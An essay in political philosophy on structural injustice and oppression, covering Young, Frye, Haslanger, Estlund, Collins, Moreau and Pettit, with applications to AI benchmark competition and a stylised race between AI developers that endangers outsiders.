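Young thought marginalisation was perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression, because people with no recognised place in a society may end up in severe poverty or worse. Money alone doesn't end it, since a pensioner with a comfortable income can still feel useless. Redistribution doesn't end exploitation either, because unchanged working arrangements will recreate the inequality. Young defined powerlessness more narrowly than domination. Most people have no direct say in major policies, but the powerless lack even the limited authority of a supervisor or a professional.

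Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains that cultural imperialism makes people both conspicuous and invisible, because others notice them as a stereotype and overlook how they see the world themselves. Violence, another of the five faces, includes the fear that members of a group share because they know they are possible targets, even if nobody has attacked them.

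Some philosophers have looked for a single account to replace the list. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Oppression*, Bascara (2020) tries to build one from Philip Pettit's theory of domination.

Frye (1983), in *Oppression*, uses a birdcage to explain why oppression can be hard to see. Someone who looks closely at one wire can't understand why the bird doesn't fly around it, and inspecting the other wires one at a time doesn't help. Someone who steps back can see that the wires together confine the bird as firmly as solid walls would. In Sandy's case, the wires are the rent, the bus routes, the queue for a subsidy and the deposit, none of which would have made her homeless by itself. The image can mislead if taken too literally, because oppressed people often have some ways out (MIT OpenCourseWare course notes).

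Frye does not consider every barrier oppressive. Traffic rules frustrate drivers but help them get where they are going. A rich playboy who breaks a leg while skiing suffers but is not oppressed, even if someone's malice caused the injury. To identify oppressive barriers, Frye asks who maintains a barrier, whose interests it serves, whether it is part of a structure that confines some group, and whether the person it hurts belongs to that group. The boundary of a racial ghetto keeps white people out and its residents in, but it protects white people's privileges and confines only the residents.

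Kim presents a harder case. Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to die in pregnancy or childbirth, and men are more likely than women to die by suicide, partly because ideas about masculinity discourage them from seeking help. Social structures contribute to both patterns, but many people would call only the racial one oppressive. Frye would probably answer that men as a group benefit from these ideas about masculinity, because men who hide their feelings win other men's respect. If Frye is right, a structure can seriously harm a group without oppressing it.

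The philosopher Sally Haslanger's essay "Oppressions: Racial and Other" (2004) draws a further distinction between oppression by agents and oppression by structures. An agent oppresses people by misusing power over them, as when a manager refuses to promote women. A structure oppresses a group when an institution creates or reinforces an unjust relation between the group and other people, and it is no accident that this relation disadvantages the group. If a company's promotions depend on attending late meetings and women do most of the childcare, the company may hold women back even though every manager wants them to succeed. Haslanger's definition of structural oppression uses the word "unjust", so it too needs a separate account of what makes a relation unjust.

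In a later chapter, which Jugov summarises, Haslanger explains why such arrangements last. Other people readily understand someone who follows an established practice, while those who depart from it suffer consequences. Existing practices also support existing power, and buildings and equipment are hard to change.

### The race for the highest score

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply Young's ideas to competition in AI. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Developers publish their systems' scores, and leaderboards rank them. A laboratory that sets a record can expect praise, citations, downloads and public trust, so its rivals have good reason to aim at the same tests. As competitive systems become more expensive, more of these rewards go to laboratories with industry money. Branford and Kraft argue that this contest produces every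 form of oppression on Young's list except violence, to which they think benchmarks contribute only indirectly.

Branford and Kraft find exploitation among the workers who write and label test questions, often for low and unstable pay, and also among researchers. University groups may produce many small improvements, but mostly rich companies are able to turn these into widely used products, and these companies also influence which tests people care about. Branford and Kraft support this mainly with earlier studies of how benchmarks steer research. They don't estimate how much value passes from universities to companies.

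Their evidence for marginalisation is more concrete. The people affected are researchers who cannot afford enough computing power, researchers who work on less widely used languages, and those whom biased AI systems serve badly. An earlier study by Kraft and colleagues found that several of the 20 question-answering benchmarks it examined contained too many questions about men and Western places. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, and the established multilingual ones are usually translated or adapted from English tests. Training data is expensive, so a company has little reason to collect material about other parts of the world if doing so won't raise its benchmark score.

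Branford and Kraft see powerlessness in the labelling workers, who must follow their clients' strict instructions; in researchers, who can publish a new benchmark but can't make anyone adopt it; and in the public, which has to take scores on trust. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had either a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure or no definition at all, and just under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems.

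On this account, cultural imperialism occurs when one group's idea of a good system becomes everyone's. For example, many researchers have measured toxic language with Perspective API, an automated scoring tool, despite its biases, so a single debatable idea of toxicity has spread through the field. People who design a test for their own language may get little attention unless they also show good results on the established tests.

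None of this requires anyone to behave badly. A researcher uses a famous test so that others can compare the results. A company spends its data budget on data that will improve its score, a journalist reports the leaderboard, and a customer picks a system near the top. Branford and Kraft call each decision "individually defensible", but each also makes the leading tests more important and gives the next person more reason to rely on them. They assume that most researchers sincerely want good tests. They add that powerful companies could change the system, which makes the injustice "avoidable" in the political theorist Maeve McKeown's sense.

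### Losing competitors and neglected outsiders

Losing a research contest is not usually oppression, even when the contest is unfair. For Young, oppression happens to social groups, such as women or Navajo people. Members usually find that they already belong to such a group, and they understand themselves partly through it. She distinguishes these groups from associations, such as companies and colleges, which people set up and join. A small laboratory is an association. Its researchers are also professionals, with expertise, some freedom in their daily work and usually other jobs they could take. The workers Young calls powerless lack these advantages.

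Branford and Kraft acknowledge the difficulty, but reply that even skilled researchers have little control over the standards by which others judge their work, and that anyone who rejects those standards may harm their career. This is a real constraint, but novelists and restaurant owners face it too. Calling it oppression would stretch the word in the way that worried Frye. Marginalisation is an even worse description of scientists whose papers get few citations, since Young was describing people at risk of destitution.

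It is also unclear how much of the inequality comes from benchmarks. If leaderboards disappeared, rich laboratories would still have the computers and would probably still get most of the attention. A public test may even help an unknown laboratory, which could otherwise struggle to prove that its system is as good as a famous rival's. The charge of oppression would be stronger if the losing laboratories were mostly in poor countries and their researchers also faced visa refusals, high computing costs and reviewers who saw no point in studying their languages. Together, those barriers might form something like Frye's cage.

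Branford and Kraft have a better case for people who are not competing for the top of a leaderboard. Labelling workers take orders, earn little and have almost no say in what they help build, much like the powerless workers Young had in mind. Speakers of languages that the leading tests leave out are not competing either, and competition gives companies a reason to neglect them. If schools, clinics and employers come to depend on AI, worse systems will limit what these speakers can do, while the same competition gives English speakers new opportunities. This comes close to the definition in *Responsibility for Justice*, including the clause about other people's opportunities.

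A biased test is a reason to expect that systems will serve some people worse, but researchers would still have to measure how much worse, and whether companies improve their systems when the tests improve.

### Secret deals and adjusted scores

Two of Branford and Kraft's examples do involve apparent wrongdoing. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and the two agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI's promise not to train the model on the benchmark was only verbal. In the other example, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the published results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In both cases, people outside the companies lacked facts they needed to interpret the scores. Even Hayek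 could call this unjust, since his rules of just conduct forbid fraud.

Branford and Kraft accept that we can often identify wrongdoers, but think blaming them would leave most of the problem in place. They are probably right. If OpenAI had announced its funding at the start and Meta had used the same model for every test, most popular benchmarks would still be in English, and poorly funded researchers would still lack computers. But if the structural harms don't depend on the deceptions, the deceptions aren't evidence of structural injustice. They mainly show that people are tempted to cheat when a high score is worth a lot.

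The claim that these practices are individually defensible is also in some tension with Branford and Kraft's demand that powerful companies answer for exploiting and gaming the tests. If a company could help reform the tests at a reasonable cost but declines because it profits from them, its inaction may be wrong, and the injustice would then have a wrongdoer. If it would lose its customers by ignoring the leaderboards, it has a better excuse, and the case is more like Sandy's. Branford and Kraft do not work out what reform would cost a company that tried it alone. According to Jugov, the philosopher David Estlund holds that an injustice gives people grounds for grievance only if culprits committed it, which would raise a difficulty even about Sandy's case.

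## The view that injustice requires someone at fault

On the third view, people suffer an injustice only when some person or organisation has done wrong. In a draft of *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, Estlund (2020) quotes the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who states the view plainly: "Once everyone has done everything justice requires of them, the world is just." If Anderson is right, anyone who calls a race between companies unjust has to say who failed to do what justice required and what they should have done.

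John Rawls seems to disagree. He thought many separate transactions, each fair, tend over time to erode the background conditions that made them fair. After a century of honest sales and bequests, for example, a few families may own most of the land. Anderson could answer that people also have a duty to keep their institutions fair, perhaps by supporting taxes that counter this effect, and that anyone who neglects this duty hasn't done everything justice requires. The dispute is then about cases in which people have met this duty too and some group is still badly off.

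In "The Heart of Racism" (1996), the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia defends a similar view about racism. Garcia argues that institutional racism cannot come to exist unless racism in some individual's heart first corrupts the institution's aims, methods, priorities or assumptions. Institutional racism can then outlast the people who began it. Garcia imagines a hostile planet whose government dislikes all human beings equally and fires a missile at Earth. The missile lands in Africa, so most of its victims are Black, but Garcia thinks it would be silly to call the attack racist. The example gives some support to the claim that racism requires racist attitudes, but it can't show that injustice in general requires fault, because the aliens are at fault for firing the missile.

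People who hold this view can accept that structures matter. The earliest use of "structural injustice" that Estlund has found is in an October 1971 *New York Times* report about Catholic bishops who wanted the Church to treat such injustice as a kind of sin. Pope John Paul II later accepted that some social structures are sinful, but he insisted that individuals bear the real responsibility for them.

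### A dilemma about resentment

Estlund is more cautious than Jugov's summary suggests. *What's Unjust about Structural Injustice?* (Estlund 2024), the published successor to the draft, poses a dilemma for everyone who uses the idea of structural injustice. Collins sets out the dilemma in detail in *Rage Against the Machine*, a reply written for the same journal. If injustice requires culprits, the idea excludes some cases that many people want to include, such as lasting gaps between races or sexes that nobody's misconduct fully explains. If it doesn't, the idea covers these cases, but it becomes hard to see why anyone should resent them.

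Estlund uses "grievance attitudes" for resentment, indignation, righteous anger and similar responses, which are fitting responses to wrongs but not to mere bad luck. Someone who stubs a toe on a stone may feel angry at it, but the anger is a kind of mistake, because the stone has not treated anybody badly. Victims of structural injustice usually think their own anger is not mistaken in this way. Whether they are right matters a lot to them and to everyone else, because widespread resentment can corrode a society.

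Estlund aims the dilemma mainly at Iris Marion Young and Sally Haslanger, who hold that structural injustice is a wrong even though it does not depend on anyone's wrongdoing. On his test, something is a wrong only if it has culprits or gives somebody warranted grievance attitudes. A philosopher who calls structural injustice a wrong without appealing to culprits therefore has to explain what else warrants the grievance.

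The 2020 draft also considers avoiding the problem by no longer calling structural injustice a wrong. Plato thought of an unjust city as malformed, much as a blunt knife is a bad knife, and a blunt knife wrongs nobody. But people who march against structural racism are objecting to a wrong, not to their society being a poor example of its kind. Rawls called social injustice a moral wrong even where no individual has acted wrongly, but Estlund can't find a satisfactory explanation of what makes it wrong and not just bad.

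### The hurricane argument

In Young's story about the housing market, Sandy's situation is unjust partly because it is unlike having a hurricane blow her house away. Estlund turns this comparison into an argument against the idea that a structure can be unjust all by itself. In the draft's version it runs roughly as follows:

1. A structural injustice is a wrong, so it warrants grievance attitudes.
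2. We can describe any type of social structure, such as a large inequality between two groups, without mentioning what caused it.
3. Nature alone could, in principle, produce an example of any type that we describe in this way.
4. A condition that nature alone produced does not warrant grievance attitudes.
5. So belonging to a certain structural type is never enough to warrant grievance attitudes, and no injustice consists in structure alone.

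If hurricanes ruin the finances of people in one region year after year while people elsewhere prosper, one group is deprived of opportunities that another enjoys. But if the weather is the only cause, nobody has grounds for resentment. The harm from real hurricanes seldom has purely natural causes, and Young herself argued that much of the devastation after Hurricane Katrina had social causes. The argument requires only that a purely natural case is possible.

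The fourth premise is hard to deny. A person who resents God for a hurricane is not a counterexample, because they believe God sent it.

It is less obvious that nature could produce every type of structure, because many structures include patterns in how people act. Estlund gives an example in which a pandemic produces such a pattern. Some business owners in a society tend to hire men, an equal number tend to hire women, and many have no tendency either way. None of them is at fault. The disease mostly kills people in their fifties and people of South Asian descent, who happen to include most of the owners who tend to hire women or have no tendency. The surviving owners mostly hire men.

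This example is only partly convincing. The disease removed the employers who had balanced the others, but a woman is still out of work because of the remaining employers' hiring decisions. She might say the pattern she objects to has human causes, even though a natural event made it more common.

Young's defenders can also object to describing a structure without its causes. Her definition of structural injustice refers to social processes that threaten people with domination or deprivation. The draft treats the resulting pattern as the structural part, and a hurricane could produce the same pattern. If the processes themselves are the structure, as Collins argues, no hurricane could satisfy the definition. But Young's defenders would still face Estlund's difficulty of explaining why a harm from blameless social processes deserves resentment when the same harm from the weather does not.

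The argument shows, at most, that a structure considered apart from its causes does not warrant grievance. It does not show that grievance requires a culprit, and Estlund is careful not to assume this. Something else about social causes might justify grievance, and in the published article Estlund invites opponents to say what it is. Gentile (2024), in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, describes Estlund as comparing structural harms to natural disasters, but the comparison is narrow. A housing shortage and a hurricane could leave the same people without homes, so any ground for resenting the shortage must lie in how it came about.

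The same reasoning applies to the race between developers A and B. An asteroid with a 20% chance of hitting the outsiders would threaten them with the same expected loss of 200, but they could not resent it. Their complaint against the race must therefore be about the source of the danger. That complaint is easy to state in the original example, because A and B each knew the odds and decided to add to the danger.

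### How far fault can reach

Before anyone looks for a kind of injustice without culprits, they should check that the culprits are really missing. Estlund thinks Young and Haslanger gave up the search too soon. Young's story clears Sandy's landlord and the other people she deals with, but it has little to say about politicians, lobbyists, or citizens who never bothered to vote. Haslanger writes that structural oppression does not lie "simply" in the moral failings of an agent, which is compatible with such failings always being part of the cause. Both often show only that nobody acted from malice. People can also be at fault in other ways:

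| Form of fault | Everyday example | Example from a race |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A driver fails to brake | A regulator with the power to require tests never uses it |
| Negligence | A driver speeds through a school zone and hits a child | A developer never checks whether its product is dangerous |
| A wrong by people now dead | Builders ignore the safety code, and the building collapses decades later | Legislators took bribes long ago to exempt the industry from testing |
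| A bad attitude | An employer looks down on some applicants because of their race | A company's directors don't care what happens to outsiders |

Good intentions don't rule out fault either. In another of Estlund's examples, an employer refuses to hire a woman "for her own good" because she has duties as a wife and mother.

Including wrongs by people who have since died greatly widens the search for someone at fault. When a badly built apartment block collapses, the builders wrong the people inside, even if the builders died years before. Similarly, much present racial inequality comes from the acts of racists who are no longer alive. If past officials drew up zoning rules to keep poor people out of the suburbs, Sandy may be their victim, even if everyone treats her decently today.

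In *Moreau on Discrimination and Wrong*, Estlund defines a culprit as someone who acts wrongly, whether or not they are to blame for it. An act is wrong in this sense if it would be blameworthy without an excuse. If two employees each steal $1,000 from the same employer, one to avoid eviction and the other to buy a stereo, the first deserves less blame, but both are culprits. Similarly, a developer that skimps on safety because it would otherwise go bankrupt may have a good excuse and still be a culprit, and the people it endangers may still suffer an injustice.

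According to the published article, organisations can also be culprits. The draft sets them aside for simplicity but cautions that an organisation is not automatically guilty when its members are innocent, because it too may have had good reasons for what it did.

Estlund suspects that such faults can account for most of what people call structural injustice, perhaps including Sandy's case. But one realistic case with no culprit would refute the view that injustice always requires one, and the draft describes how such a case could arise. Some harmful arrangements take years to change even if everyone is trying. People may not know which reform would help, or the effort needed may be more than morality can demand of each person. If the original wrongdoers are also missing, nobody can be blamed for the harm.

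Culprits can be too easy to find, because almost every institution has some wrongdoing in its past. To count, a past wrong has to help explain the harm. If an industry once bribed legislators but would have raced just as hard had they been honest, the bribes don't explain why outsiders are in danger now.

Collins points out that the culprits behind a structural injustice may be too few, or their faults too slight, to account for how serious it is. After a disaster that kills thousands, an inquiry might find only a tired inspector who skipped a form and some voters who weren't paying attention. This is a difficulty for the third view, but it doesn't refute it. When a driver glances at a phone for two seconds and kills a child, we still consider the death a wrong, even though the lapse was brief.

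### Why a duty to repair comes too late

Another way to find fault is to look at what people do once they know an arrangement is harmful. Someone could extend Raymond Plant's point about neglected flood victims to a housing market or a competitive race, and argue that we are now responsible for fixing the harm, whoever caused it, and at fault if we don't.

Estlund's draft calls the trouble with this reply the "unjust already" problem. Suppose a dangerous race begins on Monday through nobody's fault, and the government has a duty from then on to stop it. If the race is already unjust on Monday, the government's failure can't be the reason, because the government hasn't failed yet. If the race becomes unjust only on Friday, when the government decides to ignore it, then on Monday it was merely a misfortune that called for action, like a flood. Either way, the later neglect can't explain why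 the race would be unjust on Monday.

The word "responsible" makes it easy to overlook the difference between causing a problem, being to blame for it, and having a duty to fix it. A landlord who did not break the plumbing is still responsible for repairing it. Estlund recommends avoiding the word altogether.

People who are excused for causing the harm may be excused for failing to repair it on the same grounds. If Sandy's neighbours are blameless because each could do so little about the housing market, they may be just as blameless for not reforming it. Gentile reports that Goodin and Barry made a similar objection to Young in 2021, arguing that her reasons for not holding participants responsible for the past would also relieve them of responsibility for the future.

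For many real races, the "unjust already" problem makes little practical difference. If a danger has lasted ten years and a government could have reduced it in the first year, the people exposed to it have had grounds for complaint nearly the whole time. The problem is more serious for Young, who needs the arrangement itself to be unjust from the start, because its injustice is supposed to explain why people have a special duty to change it.

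### Two doctors and two developers

In competition, each party's bad behaviour may also excuse the other's. Estlund (2020) gives a medical example in *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of a book about ideals of justice. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless Dr Slice cuts him open and Dr Patch stitches him up. Neither can do the other's job. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor is going golfing, whatever the other does.

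Many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. But Slice should not cut, because nobody will stitch the wound, and Patch can't stitch a wound that doesn't exist. Three plausible claims therefore conflict: that it is morally wrong if the patient is left to die, that a wrong requires somebody to have violated an obligation, and that neither doctor had an obligation to do anything different.

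Estlund suggests giving up the claim that every wrong violates someone's obligation. A "plural requirement" that Slice cut and Patch stitch means that Slice must cut if Patch is going to stitch, that Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, and that both ought to happen. The requirement applies to the pair of actions, so neither doctor violates it alone. This describes the puzzle neatly but leaves unclear whom the patient's family should resent.

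They could resent the doctors' attitudes. Both would rather play golf than save a life, and Collins reports that in the 2024 version they are unwilling to help because of racism towards a Black patient. Estlund counts bad attitudes as a kind of fault, but distinguishes them from wrong behaviour. The attitudes explain why we think badly of the doctors, but it is harder to say whether they make the death itself a wrong, since neither doctor should have acted differently while the other was away.

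Companies in a race often say they have to hurry because their rivals will, which sounds like Slice's excuse. This excuse fails in the original example with A and B, because A's care would halve the danger to outsiders even if B hurried, whereas Slice would only make things worse for the patient by acting alone. The excuse is also inaccurate, since a selfish A would hurry whatever B did.

A small change to the race brings it closer to the doctors' case. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% whether one developer is fast or both are. If both are careful, each still gets 50. If only A is fast, A gets 80 − 20 = 60 and B gets 20 − 20 = 0. If both are fast, each gets 30. If B is fast, the outsiders' expected loss is 200 whatever A does, so A can truthfully say that being careful would protect nobody.

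Now suppose that each developer also values other people's gains and losses at half its own, which is more concern than most companies show for strangers. The following scores add A's own payoff to half the total for B and the outsiders:

| What B does | A's score if careful | A's score if fast |
|---|---|---|
| B is careful | 50 + 25 = 75 | 60 − 100 = −40 |
| B is fast | 0 − 70 = −70 | 30 − 85 = −55 |

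Each developer will be careful if it expects the other to be careful, and will hurry if it expects the other to hurry. If each has good reason to expect the other to hurry, both will. The outsiders then face a one-in-five chance of disaster, although neither developer wanted this or was indifferent to the outsiders. This case tests the third view better than the doctors' case does, because it removes the bad attitudes as well as the bad behaviour.

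Someone who believes that injustice requires a culprit could look for an omission. Perhaps A should have told B that it would be careful if B would, or perhaps a regulator should have put them in touch. If either step would have been easy and nobody took it, someone was at fault. If A and B had no way to communicate, and no regulator could have known about the race, this view implies that the outsiders were in terrible danger but suffered no injustice.

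### Anger at a structure

Collins argues that people can rightly resent a structure without resenting anyone in it. On Collins's account, a social structure is a lasting object made up of people in roles, connected by relations such as authority and dependence. It is distinct from those people in the way a machine is distinct from its parts. The housing market, for example, continues as tenants and landlords come and go. The people in the roles make real choices, but almost every option open to them helps keep the structure going, so they have too little freedom to count as culprits.

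This definition excludes some cases that Estlund includes. Slice and Patch may not be a structural injustice, because two doctors can be prejudiced even if no social role pushed them towards it. It would be one if their positions in society strongly steered them towards leaving the patient and made them less culpable for doing so.

Philosophers have proposed that people blame others to bring their moral understanding closer together, to make each other more sensitive to moral reasons, to establish shared knowledge of what has changed after a wrong, to protest, or to show commitment to a norm. Collins holds that a grievance attitude can be warranted if it serves at least one of these purposes. Anger at a structure can do so because the target of anger need not be its audience. Landlords, planners and voters are part of the housing market, and they may change what they do when they hear a tenant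 rage at it. Anger at a hurricane cannot work this way, because no one who hears it is part of the hurricane.

Anger can have good effects without being fitting, as when a child's tantrum gets them fed sooner. Collins anticipates this objection and replies that only the specific purposes of blame count, not every benefit of anger. But suppose a bus driver, through no fault of their own, hits a child. An angry crowd that blames the driver might protest against dangerous streets, show its commitment to road safety and persuade the city to lower the speed limit. Its anger would then serve several of the purposes on Collins's list, but the driver still wouldn't deserve it. Serving the purposes of blame therefore can't be enough to make anger fitting.

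Collins could say that the crowd has picked the wrong target, because the real danger to children is the street layout. That seems right, but then the anger fits because of something about the layout, and the purposes of blame no longer explain why it fits. Collins mentions two relevant features of structures, that they consist of people and that those people's conduct keeps them going. English spelling has both features. It burdens dyslexic children, millions of writers sustain it, and hardly anyone can change it alone. A parent may be exasperated by it, and complaints might persuade schools to mark more leniently, but resentment seems out of place. Without a separate account of what makes a structure unjust, Collins's argument does not explain why resentment fits a racist housing market any better.

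Some philosophers think resenting something involves demanding a response, such as an apology or a justification, which only an agent can give. Collins answers that people can respond on behalf of a structure, just as a president can apologise for something the state did centuries ago without admitting personal guilt. But a race between rival companies, unlike a state, cannot make decisions or appoint someone to speak for it, and each company would probably say that the others should apologise first.

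Zheng's distinction between summative and formative criticism, in *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*, helps to show how much Collins has established. Summative criticism gives a final verdict on how someone did, like an examination mark, while formative criticism tries to help them do better, like comments on a first draft. Zheng thinks the penalties that go with a summative verdict need special justification. The anger Collins describes works well as formative criticism of the people who hear it. But most victims who resent a structure also think they are giving a true verdict on how it has treated them, and Estlund doubts that the verdict is true.

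Anger can still be useful. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, argues that Young's model of responsibility neglects the role of emotions in moral life, which makes it less realistic and effective than it aims to be. If so, a campaign that asks people to discuss an unjust market calmly may fail where an angry one would succeed. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young's model but sees a related difficulty. Blame does not suit a harm with no identifiable perpetrator, yet it seems intolerable that nobody should face consequences for it.

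Collins also proposes, more modestly, that even if resentment requires an agent who showed too little regard for somebody, contempt and disapproval may require only a bad character, and that a structure's culture and practices can resemble one. This is more plausible, but it gives victims less than they want, because my contempt for something doesn't imply that anyone has wronged me. I can despise a cruel custom in a country I have never visited.

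Collins also asks why philosophers should begin with individual wrongdoers and then reject whatever doesn't resemble them. Anger at patriarchy or white supremacy is central to many people's lives, and a theory of resentment might start from it. This may be the best part of the reply, because Estlund accepts that such attitudes run deep and may not be optional. But a theory that starts from these attitudes must also allow us to revise them, or we could never use it to discover that some of them are mistaken.

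Defenders of structural injustice could instead reject Estlund's test. Resentment is a response to people's motives. If the idea of structural injustice is meant for harms that nobody's motives explain, it seems odd to require that such injustices justify resentment. On this view, victims would be right that they suffer an injustice but wrong to resent it, which many of them would find hard to accept.

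### Being wronged when nobody acts wrongly

The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), suggests another way someone can be wronged without anyone being at fault. She argues that discrimination can wrong someone even when the person or government that continues it is justified in doing so. The victim may then have a claim to some form of restitution. If this is right, a company that had a good reason to hurry might still have wronged the people it injured.

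Estlund finds the idea obscure. Suppose you have promised to pick me up at the airport at one in the morning, but your child falls ill and you can't reach me. You are clearly right to stay at home. On Moreau's approach, you have justifiably violated my right to a lift. Estlund thinks it at least as plausible that my right never covered such an emergency. You might still apologise, but I should tell you that there is nothing to forgive.

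A duty to compensate doesn't show that a harm was an injustice, because people can owe compensation without having wronged anyone. In some areas of law, a company that blasts rock must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. A similar rule could make developers pay for the harm they cause in a race, even if they were not at fault. That would give victims money they need, but it would not show that their resentment was fitting.

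Anyone who denies that there can be wrongs without wrongdoers has to explain why so many people seem to see them. In an online talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, Estlund (2025) proposes that harmful structures look wrong because they closely resemble the results of wrongdoing. A person standing on a ledge they know to be safe may still feel in danger. Similarly, an inequality that benefits one group can look like the work of somebody who favoured that group, and it prompts people to ask who benefits, as a detective would. If so, the impression of a wrong is no evidence that one exists. Estlund left the question open in 2024 but leans more clearly against structural wrongs in this talk.

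A housing market that excludes poor people and a landlord who deliberately excludes them may look alike because both have the feature that makes exclusion wrong, so the resemblance alone doesn't show which impression is mistaken. Estlund would need to show that people stop seeing a wrong once they are sure no one committed it.

The race between two well-meaning developers is a useful case here because no one gained from it. Some people's sense of injustice will probably fade when they realize this, as Estlund's explanation predicts. Others will still object that two companies were able to put strangers in such danger without asking them. This is an objection to the companies' power, but Estlund thinks the hurricane argument applies to that as well.

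## The view that the wrong lies in unchecked power over others

Suppose an enslaved man has a kind master who lets him do whatever he likes, and probably always will. The man is still unfree, because everything he enjoys depends on the master staying kind. Political philosophers in the republican tradition use this example to argue that one person's power over another can be objectionable even if it is never used. On the fourth view, a dangerous race is objectionable for the same reason. Outsiders have a complaint as soon as competitors can endanger them without giving them a say.

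The philosopher Philip Pettit is the most influential modern republican. As Maheshwari and Nyholm explain in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), Pettit counts a person's choice as free only if they can choose between the options and nobody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere. Anyone with such a power dominates that person. A power is uncontrolled when the people subject to it have no control over its use. Its holder can then use it at will, meaning without needing a legitimate reason, and with impunity, meaning without facing any significant penalty or having to justify it.

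This definition includes neither harm nor malice. Many liberals think people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, which would make the kind master's slave free for now. Pettit also considers how easily that could change. If the master woke up in a bad mood, the slave could lose everything. So he may study the master's moods and flatter him, which is a burden even if the master never interferes.

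It is also possible to interfere with people without dominating them. A court that fines speeding drivers interferes with them, but it has to follow laws that the drivers can help to change, and they can appeal the fine.

### Risks that people cannot refuse

Maheshwari and Nyholm apply Pettit's definition to risk. One of their examples comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving cars, threw rocks at them and waved guns. A car had nearly hit the O'Polka family's ten-year-old son, and Mrs O'Polka complained that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states with stricter safety rules, such as California, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

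In the other example, from March 2020, contractors sent janitors to clean Amazon offices in San Francisco without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the rooms. But Amazon took care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. Ms Carrion, a cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup, said she would not have gone to work if she had known. She did not catch the virus, and the car missed the boy, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think the companies wronged both families anyway.

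On their account, imposing a risk on people dominates them when it makes their safety depend on someone else's will, or when someone uses uncontrolled power to decide which safe options they have. Such cases usually involve unequal power, dependence and a lack of control. Ms Carrion couldn't have exposed her employers to the virus without risking her job. She depended on them because she stood to lose a lot by leaving, whereas a swimmer who dislikes a coach's methods can often find another coach. She also had no control over how her employers used their power.

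Maheshwari and Nyholm call unequal power a core feature of these cases, but they don't treat it as strictly necessary, because they think two drunk drivers who endanger each other also dominate each other. Malice isn't necessary either, since they say the company in Chandler was merely negligent.

The outsiders in the race between developers A and B fit this account well. They can't refuse the danger, contest it or punish a developer for creating it. Pettit's definition implies that A and B dominate them even if both developers are careful, because the outsiders are then safe only until one of the developers changes its mind. A truce would therefore remove the danger, but A and B would still dominate the outsiders.

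Philosophers who object to risk for other reasons may also recommend different remedies. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying death traps in their path, which leaves them fewer safe routes even if they never step on a trap. Maria Paola Ferretti also focuses on the options people lose, and suggests compensating them with new ones. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that compensated people may still be at someone else's mercy. They would rather give people a say in decisions about the risks they face, and ways to hold the decision-makers accountable.

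If A chose to pay the outsiders 100, the full expected cost of its haste, they would still depend on A's goodwill. A liability law would be better because it would force A to pay, but A could still choose to endanger them and pay.

This account may make too many actions wrong, because almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. A frisbee may hit a stranger in the park, and every driver endangers pedestrians. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that such activities may involve a little domination, but that their benefits often outweigh it. This answer is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. It also lets a developer argue that its product is useful enough to justify the domination.

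A better answer may be that drivers don't have uncontrolled power. They need licences and insurance, courts punish reckless driving, and most of the people at risk can vote for the politicians who make the rules. Even so, it is hard to say exactly which risks people may impose. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) reports that many philosophers believe we have a right that others not expose us to risk, but run into notorious puzzles when they try to say what this right involves.

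One could also object that Ms Carrion's employers already dominated her, so the risk was only a symptom of that domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination comes in degrees and may affect only some parts of a person's life. An employer who already controls a cleaner's hours gains further power by deciding whether her workplace is safe. The objection matters less for the race, because the developers may have had no power over most outsiders before the race began.

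Domination does not explain every wrongful risk. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui said that two girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Critics thought the experiment might give the girls cancer later in life. Pettit's theory concerns how adults should treat one another, so it can't easily explain why it was wrong to put the girls at risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that different risks may be wrong for different reasons. A race endangers children too, so the objection to unchecked power can be only part of the case against it.

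### Power created by a storm

Estlund extends the hurricane argument to domination with the example of Plainville, where a storm destroys the police and domination results from natural causes. To fill in the story, suppose that one family is much stronger than its neighbours. The police used to keep it in check, but now it could take whatever it wanted with impunity. The family had nothing to do with the storm and has no wish to rob anyone. On Pettit's definition it now dominates its neighbours, but on the first morning after the storm they have nobody to resent for this.

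Collins defines a social structure as a lasting network of people in roles, so a defender of the fourth view could say that the storm did not create the whole structure. It removed the police, but people had already made one family stronger than the rest. This reply is weak, because the storm could also have made one family stronger, for instance by ruining every other household.

A more promising point is that Pettit is defining when people are unfree, which is different from when someone has wronged them. The neighbours are unfree on the first morning even though nobody has wronged them. They will have a complaint later if the family uses its power or obstructs a new police force, but that later complaint can't make their situation unjust from the start.

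Plainville therefore refutes the claim that domination is always a wrong, but it does not show that it is permissible to seek unchecked power over others, use it to endanger them or resist attempts to control it.

Real competitors rarely resemble the family in Plainville. A and B chose to build something dangerous and then hurried. The race between two well-meaning developers is a harder case, because each hurries only when it has good reason to expect the other to hurry. Perhaps neither acts wrongly, but either could create the whole danger alone, and the outsiders could do nothing about it.

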